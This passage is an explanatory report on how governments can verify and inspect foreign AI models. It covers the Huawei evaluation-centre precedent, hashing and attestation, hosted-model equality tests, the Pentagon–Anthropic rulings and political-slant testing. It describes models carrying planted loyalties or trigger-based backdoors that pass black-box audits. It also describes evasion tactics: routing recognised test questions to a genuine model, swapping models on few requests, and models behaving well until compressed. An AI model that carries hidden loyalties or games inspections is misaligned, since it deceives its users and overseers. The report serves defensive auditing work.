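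Data monitoring may work better against loyalties than against simple backdoors. The loyalty took about 60,000 training conversations, including those that taught the model when not to act on it, while a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase took fewer than 1,000 examples under the same training method. In both cases, the inspector would have to trust that the supplier had handed over the data it really used.

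*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* concludes that auditors probably need to examine the weights and the training data as well as query the model. That is a sensible inference from how badly queries did, but the experiment included no test of the weights, so it cannot show that one would have succeeded.

### Protecting the weights without weakening the inspection

Suppliers have good reason to fear leaks, and Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the risk. Inspectors could send their tests over a network to the supplier's machines, so that the weights stay on those machines. They could develop the tests on a mock version of the model first. They could also work in a secure room at the supplier's offices, under contracts and conflict-of-interest rules like those that bind financial auditors. A remote connection would still need careful design, because some measurements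 of a model's internal activity would let an outsider reconstruct the weights.

These arrangements protect the supplier from the inspectors, but a government that suspects the supplier also needs protection from it. If the supplier's machines run the tests, the supplier can see what the inspectors are looking for and could run the tests on a clean copy of the model. Testing in a room at the supplier's offices is somewhat better because the inspectors can ask questions and look around, but they still depend on the supplier to load the right weights.

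Inspecting the model in a room in the buyer's country would be safer for the government. The supplier would load the weights onto isolated machines that the government had bought, and both sides would control what left the room. Britain made a similar arrangement with Huawei for telecoms equipment.

### The Huawei centre

Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network. In 2010 it agreed with the government on how to manage the security risks, and that November it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the centre and paid all its costs, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015). The staff were Huawei employees, but they had to be British nationals with the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Their main obligation was to satisfy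 GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee found this odd and warned in 2013 of "Huawei effectively policing themselves". It wanted GCHQ to take over. ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BTs Chinese Kit* (2013) reported that the centre was only then approaching full operation, more than seven years after BT awarded the contract.

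Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, reviewed the centre and decided to leave its staff on Huawei's payroll. In the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), he accepted that this appeared to create a conflict of interest but argued that it was the best way to keep full access to Huawei's equipment, code and engineers. Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of its suppliers would have hindered outsiders. Darroch recommended stronger supervision, with GCHQ leading the choice of senior staff.

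The government set up an Oversight Board in early 2014. A GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and other members came from government departments and British network operators. If they disagreed, GCHQ had the final say. The government also paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check each year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. These checks found mostly minor problems. In 2019, for example, Huawei answered eight of the centre's 57 requests for hardware and software late, and three reports on low-impact flaws reached the company before the centre had formally sent them to the government or the operators.

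By the end of that year the centre had 39 staff. They read source code, tested equipment and built tools to search Huawei's software automatically. During 2019 they completed 42 evaluations of individual products and four of larger parts of operators' networks, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). They normally reported a flaw to the government, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was nationally significant, they could delay giving Huawei the details until operators had had time to protect their networks, as they did in 2019.

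In 2015 the board was satisfied that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks. According to Telecoms Tech News (2019), the board's 2018 report was the first without this assurance. The board has since offered only "limited assurance", mainly because Huawei's engineering was poor. Huawei's programmers ignored the company's secure coding rules, and its products contained outdated components. In 2019, while fixing a set of critical flaws, Huawei added a command that switched off some of a product's other defences.

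The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, did not believe that these defects were the work of the Chinese state. This was a judgement about likely causes that source code alone could not prove. Darroch had written in 2013 that the flaws found by then "could be explained" as genuine weaknesses or coding errors. Well-designed sabotage could be explained the same way, as the intelligence services behind Crypto AG understood.

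### Matching the code to the equipment

The inspectors also struggled to establish that they were reading the right code. Programmers write source code, and a build process turns it into the program that runs on the equipment. To check that the source code they read matched the programs running on British networks, the inspectors had to build a program from it themselves and show that it was equivalent to the installed one. They called this binary equivalence.

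For most of the centre's first nine years, its staff could not prove that the code they were reading was in use. Their first attempt failed in 2011 because the Huawei team that supplied the code had been extracting only part of it. In December 2016 Huawei promised the full code and the tools to build it, and the full code appears to have arrived from 2017. By 2018 the centre had matched one product, but no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with their networks. By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds, but the NCSC still doubted that this would last because Huawei was doing it as a special project for Britain and not as a normal part of making its products.

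The work was harder because Britain's four operators ran five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei said the versions came from a single global product line, but the NCSC saw no evidence of this, so it could not rely on inspections elsewhere.

American trade sanctions reduced the assurance the centre could give more than any of its own findings did. They delayed the purchase of some testing tools and led Huawei to replace American components with others that the inspectors would have to study from scratch. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products because it feared it could no longer provide enough assurance about them, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). The government announced at the same time that Huawei equipment would be removed from Britain's 5G networks by 2027.

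The public has learned little about the centre since then. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that no annual report had appeared since 2021, although work in Banbury continued. The government later ended the oversight committee and said "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

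### What carries over to AI

Huawei opened its source code to British inspectors because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain. A company that wants to sell a hosted model to a large government has a similar reason to accept inspection. That reason is missing when a company gives its weights away. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen without paying Alibaba, so Alibaba would lose little by refusing an American request to see its training data. Governments will therefore probably have the weights of some foreign models and bargaining power over the suppliers of others, but seldom both for the same model.

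A similar centre for AI could adopt much of the British arrangement, including vetted staff who have the supplier's cooperation, annual checks on their independence and a board on which the government has the final say. It would also need to be free to choose which products it analyses. The HCSEC Oversight Board said it was vital that the NCSC alone decide this, after a contractual matter limited the choice of products in 2020.

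The technical work would be harder than it was with Huawei. Huawei's code was messy, but specialists could read it and compare it with the company's own coding rules. They can't do either with a model's weights. Even 39 experts with complete access to a leading model would probably give less assurance than the centre gave about Huawei.

An AI inspector would also face two versions of the matching problem. It is fairly easy to check that the weights under inspection are the ones in use if the government runs its own copy, but hard if the supplier hosts the model. In either case, it is hard to check that the weights came from the training data the supplier disclosed. The centre could rebuild a Huawei program from its source code, but retraining a leading model would take a data centre and a lot of money.

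The inspectors would also need to work faster, because AI companies often replace their leading models within months, while the NCSC's target was to evaluate every relevant Huawei product at least once every two years. They might also need to be more careful about what they told the supplier. Reporting flaws promptly helped Huawei fix its mistakes, but a supplier that had planted a backdoor would learn from such a report which trigger the inspectors had found and how to hide the next one better.

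### Government testing bodies

In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that has already examined DeepSeek's models. Dillingham and colleagues argue that CAISI, the NSA and the agencies' own testers have every incentive to catch a model that favours its developer or a foreign power. They are less confident that these bodies would look for a model that favours the executive branch, because they all belong to it. The executive branch also has power over AI developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four leading ones, each worth up to $200 million, and other departments control chip exports and enforce competition law. Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to create its own testing team.

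The argument concerns American politics, but it matters even more to foreign buyers. A European ministry that wants to know whether an American model favours the US government cannot rely on a clean result from a body that answers to that government, such as CAISI. CAISI has a stronger incentive to find manipulation in Chinese models, although it may also be too ready to see it there.

The UK AI Security Institute helped run the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues, so it has worked on the kind of backdoor an inspector would look for. It would be a more natural partner for a European government worried about an American supplier, but Britain is a close intelligence ally of the United States, so a cautious buyer might want a second opinion.

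A testing body's technical skill is of limited use without access to the model. In a January 2024 survey by Casper and colleagues, the known outside audits of leading private models were voluntary and relied mostly on querying the model, with some documentation from the developer. Dillingham and colleagues still describe most outside auditors as limited to queries. An announcement that a national institute has "tested" a model could refer to any of the levels of access, so before relying on a testing body's verdict, a government should find out whether the body saw the weights, whose machines ran the tests and whether the supplier could have refused.

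### What a small state can do

A country without such a body can still do some of the work itself. Queries cost little, and a few officials can test a model on the country's own disputes, language and paperwork. This is also the part a foreign inspector is least likely to do well. A backdoor aimed at a small state might depend on the name of one of its ministries or the format of its customs forms, and an inspector in London or Washington may not think to try them.

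The small state will probably need a partner for work on the weights. The Huawei centre offers a modest precedent. In 2015 it had two active arrangements to inspect equipment for foreign governments, according to a footnote in the HCSEC Oversight Board's first report. Both Huawei and the British government had to agree, and British work took priority. A small state that uses another country's inspectors should expect similar terms and may have to wait.

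Several countries could also set up a joint team. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. An AI team could start much smaller, as the Huawei centre did in 2014 with about 25 people. But even Britain had trouble finding people with the necessary skills who could pass the security checks and were willing to work in Banbury.

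Joint inspection is most practical for open-weight models. Every country can download the same file and confirm that its copy matches the one the team examined, so one thorough inspection can serve them all. Hosted models are harder to inspect jointly because the supplier could give the team a clean version and one member state a different one, so each member would need a way to check the version it receives.

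An inspection team drawn entirely from the supplier's allies might miss what the supplier most wanted to hide, or prefer not to report it. Including countries with different interests would make a cover-up harder, but it would also make the supplier more worried about leaks.

Countries that buy together can also demand more. Huawei accepted inspection to keep a large market, but few AI companies would build a secure room for a single small ministry. A group of governments could make a shared contract conditional on access to the weights, notice of every new version, and the right to bring in inspectors of their choice. They would have to negotiate these terms before signing, while they could still refuse to buy.

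## Checking that the inspected model is the one in use

An inspection is evidence only about the copy of the model that the inspectors examined. If a ministry uses a different copy, the result may not apply, even if nobody intended to deceive. In 2025, Anthropic's model Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), this happened because the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version rather than Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes for national security users. An inspector who had tested only Claude Gov might not have seen the refusals.

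### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a hash of 64 characters. It reads the file in small blocks and scrambles each one into a running result, so a change anywhere in the file gives a completely different hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

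Suppose inspectors in Oslo have examined an open-weight model and published a hash for each of its files. A ministry in Lisbon downloads the model and recalculates the hashes, which takes a few minutes. The table shows the first eight characters of each hash, with invented values.

| File | Inspectors' hash | Ministry's hash |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 9f3c71e0 | 9f3c71e0 |
| Weights, part 2 | 52ab08d4 | 52ab08d4 |
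| Conversation template | c617e92b | 0d84f3a5 |

If all 64 characters match for the first two files, the ministry has exactly the weights that the inspectors examined. But its template, a small file that formats a conversation before it reaches the model, is different. A template can insert instructions, much as a system prompt does, so the ministry should find out what changed before it runs the model. In this case it can do that by reading the file.

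The choice of hash function matters because a dishonest supplier could try to prepare two files with the same hash, submit one for inspection and deliver the other. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts with SHA-256, far more than any computer could make. An ordinary computer can produce one in seconds with MD5, an older function that some websites still use.

The ministry also needs to know that the list of hashes is genuine, since a hacker who can replace a model on a website can usually replace the hashes beside it. A digital signature solves this by using a secret key to calculate a code from the list, which anyone can check with a matching public key. The check fails if a single character of the list changes. A supplier's signature proves that the files came from the supplier, which protects the ministry against outsiders but not against the supplier.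 A signature from the inspectors is more useful because it ties the files to a particular inspection.

Matching hashes prove that the ministry has the same model the inspectors examined, including any backdoor they missed. Neither a hash nor a signature is evidence that the model is free of covert manipulation.

Hashes also stop matching if the ministry itself changes the weights. Many users compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, so that it runs on cheaper machines. The compressed model behaves slightly differently, and a supplier could in principle train a model to behave well until it is compressed. The inspectors should therefore test the version that the ministry will run.

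### Malicious code in a model file

A model file can contain an ordinary computer virus as well as weights. Developers using the programming language Python have often stored models in a format called pickle, which can contain commands that the computer runs when it opens the file. Such a command might copy passwords or open a connection to an outside machine. Security scanners can look for these commands, though a skilled attacker may disguise them. A safer format, safetensors, holds only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, with no commands to run.

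These precautions do not protect against a backdoor in the weights. A manipulated model's weights are still only numbers, and the harm comes from what the model writes when the trigger appears. A supplier that announces its files have passed a malware scan has ruled out malicious code in the files, but a buyer could easily take this as reassurance that the weights have no backdoor.

### Tracing a renamed model

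A government that buys software with a model inside it may not know where the model came from. The origin matters because Zhan and colleagues found that a backdoor can partly survive further training by a new owner. Comparing hashes can't identify the origin of a model that has been trained further, because the training changes the files.

An inspector who has the weights can compare them with those of public models. Training starts from random numbers, so models that two companies train separately have unrelated weights, even if their designs are the same. Further training of an existing model usually changes each weight only a little. A close match across billions of weights is therefore strong evidence that one model descends from the other, or both from a common ancestor. Somebody could hide the match by reordering the model's internal parts, which needn't affect its answers, and the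 inspector would have to undo the reordering first. The comparison also can't identify a model that a company trained from scratch on another model's answers, though such a model may have picked up some of the other's opinions.

Inspectors without access to the weights can't rely on asking a model what it is, because a seller can easily make it answer falsely. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba a system prompt claiming that each was Llama, made by Meta, and their answers generally matched the prompt.

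Writing style is a better guide to which model is in use. Cai and colleagues report that in earlier work, a program trained on samples of different models' writing identified the right model about 98 percent of the time, and could tell larger from smaller models in the same family about 80 percent of the time. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that another method, LLMmap, can distinguish 42 model versions with over 95 percent accuracy using only eight carefully chosen questions. But both methods pick from a list of known models, and a heavily retrained model, such as Cursor's Composer 2, might not resemble any of them. A contract that requires the seller to name the original model is a sensible addition, because a false answer would then at least have legal consequences.

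### Comparing a hosted model with a reference copy

If someone else hosts the model, a government cannot check it by hashing its file. It can still send the same requests to the hosted model and to a trusted reference copy, and compare the answers. Because the same model can answer the same request differently each time, the government must compare many answers statistically.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) set out the approach that most later researchers have built on. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from both sources and calculates how similar they are, for instance by counting the positions at which two answers have the same word fragment. The test then combines three averages:

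difference = similarity within the hosted answers + similarity within the reference answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

Suppose two answers from the hosted model match at 20 positions on average, and so do two answers from the reference copy. If an answer from one source and an answer from the other also match at 20 positions on average, the difference is 20 + 20 − (2 × 20) = 0, as it should be for a single model. If they match at only 14, the difference is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. To check whether chance could explain a difference of 12, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the difference, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 percent of these random splits give a difference of 12 or more, the tester concludes that the models differ.

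With about ten answers per prompt, the 2024 test detected a range of alterations at a median rate of 77.4 percent. When the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. These differences are not proof of cheating, since compressing a model to save money can also change its answers.

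Cai and colleagues got much weaker results when they focused on compression. The style-recognition program could not tell compressed models from the originals. Its accuracy was between 48.7 and 51.7 percent, and guessing would have scored 50. The statistical test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20 percent of the time, and usually close to 5 percent, which is its false-alarm rate when the provider is honest. It worked better on larger models, but only if the provider did not mix in answers from the original.

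This result matters because it shows that the test can fail to detect a change to a model, and a supplier planning to deceive a ministry would try to keep the change small. The ministry has little reason to fear compression itself.

Newer tests are cheaper and more sensitive. Honest providers run the same model in many legitimate ways, so a test that reacts to every difference will wrongly flag some of them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) was designed to avoid this. It uses a local copy of the genuine model to calculate how likely that model would have been to write the answers received. The method kept false alarms within the chosen limit on all 26 honest services tested, and it detected a provider that swapped the model for 10 percent of requests. This took a few hundred requests and cost cents. A supplier that swapped the model for one request in a thousand would probably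 escape detection, because 500 requests would have only about a 39 percent chance of including even one substituted answer.

Some suppliers also report the probabilities their models assign to candidate words, which allows a much finer comparison than text alone. Cai and colleagues found that, as of March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek disclosed probabilities for up to 20 candidate words, while Anthropic and Mistral disclosed none. Suppliers can withdraw this information, and several restricted related features after researchers used them to reconstruct details of the models.

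### What a matching answer leaves open

A supplier can pass any of these tests if it recognises them. Cai and colleagues describe a provider whose software checks incoming requests against known test questions, sends any matches to the genuine model and sends all other requests to the substitute. Inspectors can make their tests harder to recognise by sending unpublished questions from ordinary staff accounts, mixed in with real work.

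A backdoor is a more fundamental difficulty. If a supplier replaced the inspected model with one identical except for a backdoor, the two would answer alike on every request without the trigger, so a statistical comparison could run for years without detecting the change. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, used the 2024 test to show that some were not delivering the models they advertised, including one that sold access to "GPT-5". It also warns that a pass does not prove the reseller is always supplying the advertised model, since the test covers only the samples examined.

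The comparison also needs a reference copy. If a cloud company hosts an open-weight model, a government can make its own copy. For a private model, the only genuine copy belongs to the supplier. The best substitute is to record a large set of the model's answers while inspectors control the weights, and later compare the service's answers with them.

### Chips that vouch for what they run

Hardware attestation offers a way to check a hosted model without guessing from its answers. It relies on processors with a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The check has four steps:

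1. During the inspection, the inspectors record hashes of the weights, the system prompt and the software that runs the model.
2. When the supplier starts the service, the machine calculates hashes of what it loads into the sealed area.
3. The ministry's computer sends a fresh random number. The chip returns this number with the hashes, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The random number prevents the supplier from replaying an old reply.
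4. The ministry's computer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the inspectors' list. If they match, it encrypts its requests so that only the sealed area can read them.

This would let a government confirm which private model it was using while the supplier kept the weights secret. It would also largely avoid the problem of matching inspected code to installed equipment, which occupied the Huawei centre for years.

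The buyer must trust the chipmaker, which holds or certifies the keys, and the software that calculates the hashes. It must also trust that nobody has extracted a key from the hardware, which the supplier keeps in its own building and can work on for as long as it wants. Most of the chips that run leading models come from American companies. That may reassure an American agency worried about a Chinese model, but a European ministry worried about an American model would be relying on a second company subject to American law. Attestation would protect the ministry against a dishonest supplier, but less well against a determined state.

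Cai and colleagues call secure hardware promising, but note that it depends on particular equipment and on suppliers agreeing to use it. In theory, a mathematical proof could show that a particular model had produced an answer, with no need to trust a chip, but calculating such proofs for a large model takes far too much computing. Like a hash, both approaches can only confirm which model is in use, not whether the inspected model was covertly manipulated.

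### Changes after delivery

A government that runs its own copy of a model can decide when to replace it, but a supplier can change a hosted model without renaming it and may still regard it as the same product. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, a service labelled with a particular version and date may not be configured as it was when last evaluated. The paper treats this as a separate problem from substitution.

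Frequent checking used to be expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reduced the cost by searching for inputs on which a model is almost equally likely to choose either of two next words. Even a tiny change in the weights can then change which word it picks. Sending these inputs repeatedly detected changes at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that uses only text output. A ministry using this method would learn that the model had changed, but not whether the change was harmless. To help inspectors determine that, the contract should require the supplier to announce every change and keep the old version available while inspectors test the new one.

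System prompts need to be checked in the same way. xAI published its prompts after the Grok incidents, but the published record was incomplete, so a ministry should ask for the prompt to be included in the attestation, or at least sent to it directly. The ministry should run all of these checks from its own account, because a supplier can change the service for a single customer.

The supplier can also switch off a hosted model, and its government may order it to. On 12 June 2026 the White House barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by suspending both for all users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A foreign ministry that relied on either model would have lost it with almost no warning, regardless of its contract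 or its supplier's honesty.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 American courts examined whether a supplier could disable or alter a model after delivering it. The dispute began over contract terms. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March the department's head, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

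Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, made the technical case. In a memorandum of 2 March he argued that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Two weeks later he told the court in California it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter the model or shut it off.

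Anthropic replied that it could not do so. As evidence, it said that a model on the department's systems is a fixed file, and that the company cannot access, alter or shut down the model or see the department's requests. An update is a completely new model, and cloud companies and the department test each one before using it. The ban on certain uses was only in the contract, and nothing in the software enforced it.

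The government did not rebut this evidence. In his next declaration, on 24 March, Michael no longer mentioned a shutdown and discussed only the risk from updates. The department's lawyers later argued that real-time access was not its "true concern", and that the threat was a future version that Anthropic had "poisoned".

On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic. She found no reason to think that the company would sabotage its models, and noted that many technology suppliers could hide something in an update if they wanted to. The law covered sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she thought it did not apply to a company that openly refused contract terms.

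On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation two to one. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The law in this case is broader. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read it as covering manipulation by anyone, whatever their motives. Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch. The judges answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

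The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. Neither found that Anthropic could tamper with a delivered copy, and the D.C. majority relied on what the company might do to the next one. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, had made the same point at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI in three months "will be totally different from the AI of today". Such rapid change is a problem for any government that wants both the security of a fixed copy and the abilities of the latest model.

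Lin observed that the department had not explained why its own tests would miss a hidden bias. Those tests consisted of giving the model realistic prompts and judging its answers, and the department could have pointed out that auditors using this method have missed planted loyalties in experiments. But that argument would apply to every supplier, so it would not show that Anthropic was more likely than its competitors to plant anything.

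On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. The California ruling blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

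## Testing for political slant

Once inspectors have confirmed which model they are testing, they can examine its answers. Political slant is a good first test because it requires only querying the model. Deciding what counts as slant is harder, since people who disagree about a dispute will also disagree about which answers are biased.

### How to run the test

Suppose a Danish ministry wants to know whether an American model favours the United States over Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom that President Trump has said he wants to acquire. The ministry could test the model in five steps:

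1. Write contested questions and matching control questions. A contested question might ask whether Greenlanders would gain from closer ties with the United States. Its control might ask the same about New Caledonia and Australia, where the supplier's government has much less at stake.
2. Ask every question several times in English, Danish and Greenlandic.
3. Put the same questions to models from other countries, such as France's Mistral and China's Qwen.
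4. Translate the answers into one language, remove anything that identifies the model, and arrange them in pairs.
5. Ask people with different views on Greenland which answer in each pair is more favourable to the United States.

If the scorers choose the American model's answer much more than half the time on Greenland, but about half the time on the controls, the model leans towards the United States compared with the others. The scorers don't have to agree on what a neutral answer would be, because even a Danish nationalist and an admirer of the United States can often agree on which of two answers favours the United States more.

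*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to compare languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, one to a question in Chinese and one to the same question in English. Both answers were shown in the same language, without labels. On questions about China, the assistants found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3 percent of the time. On other subjects the figure was about 50 percent, which suggests that GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

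Blunt political questions are not enough to test for slant. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) also varied what the models knew about the user and gave them tasks that touched on politics only indirectly. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested six models in nine languages on dilemmas about matters such as bribery and tax evasion. When the wording only hinted at corrupt institutions, the models' judgements varied more between languages than they did on purely personal dilemmas. When the wording named the corruption openly, the extra variation was too small to rule out chance. The difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant either, so it would be sensible to use both.

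The number of questions also affects the result. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, paired sensitive questions about China with similar ones about other countries. One pair matched the Tiananmen killings with the shooting of student protesters at Kent State University in Ohio. He measured how much more often each model censored the questions about China. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, the gap was 88 percentage points with eight pairs and 9 with 32 pairs. For Baidu's ERNIE, it went from −50 to +74, so the smaller test wrongly indicated that ERNIE censored the questions about other countries more often.

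Governments can use another model to score thousands of answers faster than people could, but people should score a random sample of the answers to check its scores. Frank found that AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human judges did. An AI judge may also share the slant it is supposed to measure.

### What to measure without a neutral zero

Ozerov's scale runs from −1 to +1. He counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, describes the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or sides with government authority. He is commendably open about his point of view, but a tester in Beijing would choose a different zero point. An answer that agrees with an official position can also be correct, for example, that China has the world's longest high-speed rail network.

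Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT, Claude and Gemini models how far they agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine. A score of zero meant equal agreement with both sides, but few people on either side would call that neutral. A model would have to agree as strongly that Russia was justified in using force to keep Ukraine out of NATO as that Ukraine was justified in seeking to join.

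An auditor can measure differences instead, and each kind of comparison has its own weakness.

| What the auditor compares | Example | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Different models on the same question | An American, a French and a Chinese model on Greenland | A lean that all the models share |
| Different languages in the same model | The war in Ukraine, in Russian and in Ukrainian | A lean that is equal in every language |
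| Matching questions about different countries | Tiananmen and Kent State | Real differences between the two events |
| Answers and a government's official claims | Chinese Communist Party talking points | A lean towards anyone else |
| Answers and a list of established facts | Whether a summary of a trade dispute mentions who imposed the first tariff | Differences of opinion that break no facts |

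Only the last comparison directly tests for omissions, and it takes the most work because someone has to write the list for every subject.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI, the American testing body, compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models* reported that the test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, and that the party's line appeared in answers to both English and Chinese prompts.

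The ratio does not show how common the narratives were, because four times as many could mean 4 percent against 1, or 80 against 20. In December CAISI published percentages for another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528. Its English answers agreed with 7 percent, and its Spanish and Arabic answers with very few. An agency that tested Kimi only in English would have been much more reassured than one that tested it in Chinese. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these scores are not comparable with those from September.

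Some of CAISI's major evaluations since then have not tested for slant. Its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered ability and cost, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered ability, security and safeguards. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that American testing of Chinese models has been "slow and sporadic". CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed in the Commerce Department for months.

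Academics have partly filled the gap. Messing, one of Waight's co-authors, had an AI judge compare nine current models' answers about China, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's ranked as the most favourable in both English and Chinese.

CAISI's method is of limited use to most other governments. It checks for the Chinese Communist Party's narratives and compares results against American models, so it could not detect a model that repeated the US government's claims. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the DeepSeek results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", a warning that a Danish official could also apply to American models.

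### Refusals and steered answers

Frank's results for Alibaba's Qwen family show that the simplest measure of censorship, how often a model declines to answer, can mislead. He asked each model 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, and an AI judge scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda).

| Model | Release | Refusals out of 16 | Average score of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
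| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

Alibaba's new models answered every question, but the judge gave their answers the worst possible score. When Frank asked about the matching events in other countries, the models' answers scored about 1. An inspector who counted refusals would wrongly conclude that Alibaba had stopped censoring its models in 2026.

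The trend in refusals could be partly chance, since each model got only 16 questions, and a single AI judge assigned the scores. But human reviewers also read the oldest model's answers and classed 94 percent of them as propaganda, so the steering is hard to dismiss. In June 2025 the China Media Project (2025) described the same pattern in DeepSeek's R1-0528, which answered sensitive questions with stock responses in the government's framing.

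Steering is also worse for the user than a refusal. An official who gets a refusal knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but one who gets a fluent, steered answer has no such warning. Tests for slant should therefore score refusals, evasions and steered answers separately. The reviewers in Frank's study agreed well on what was propaganda but much less on what was evasion, so evasions need the clearest scoring rules.

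### Where the slant enters

A supplier has more control over slant if it comes mostly from post-training than if it comes from bulk internet text. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven models before and after post-training, in English, French and Chinese. They wrote 79 short scenarios in which two countries clash, for example when one shoots down the other's aircraft, and filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries. They asked each model which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. To cancel out any preference for the country named first, they swapped the order of the names. They based their main results on the 31 scenarios in which the two questions usually produced consistent answers.

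The scores are in log-odds. Zero means the model is equally likely to side with China or its opponent, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China, and +3 means about 20 to 1. These are the results in English:

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |
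| Mistral, LLaMA 3 and Gemma 4 | −0.73 to −0.15 | −2.77 to −0.96 |

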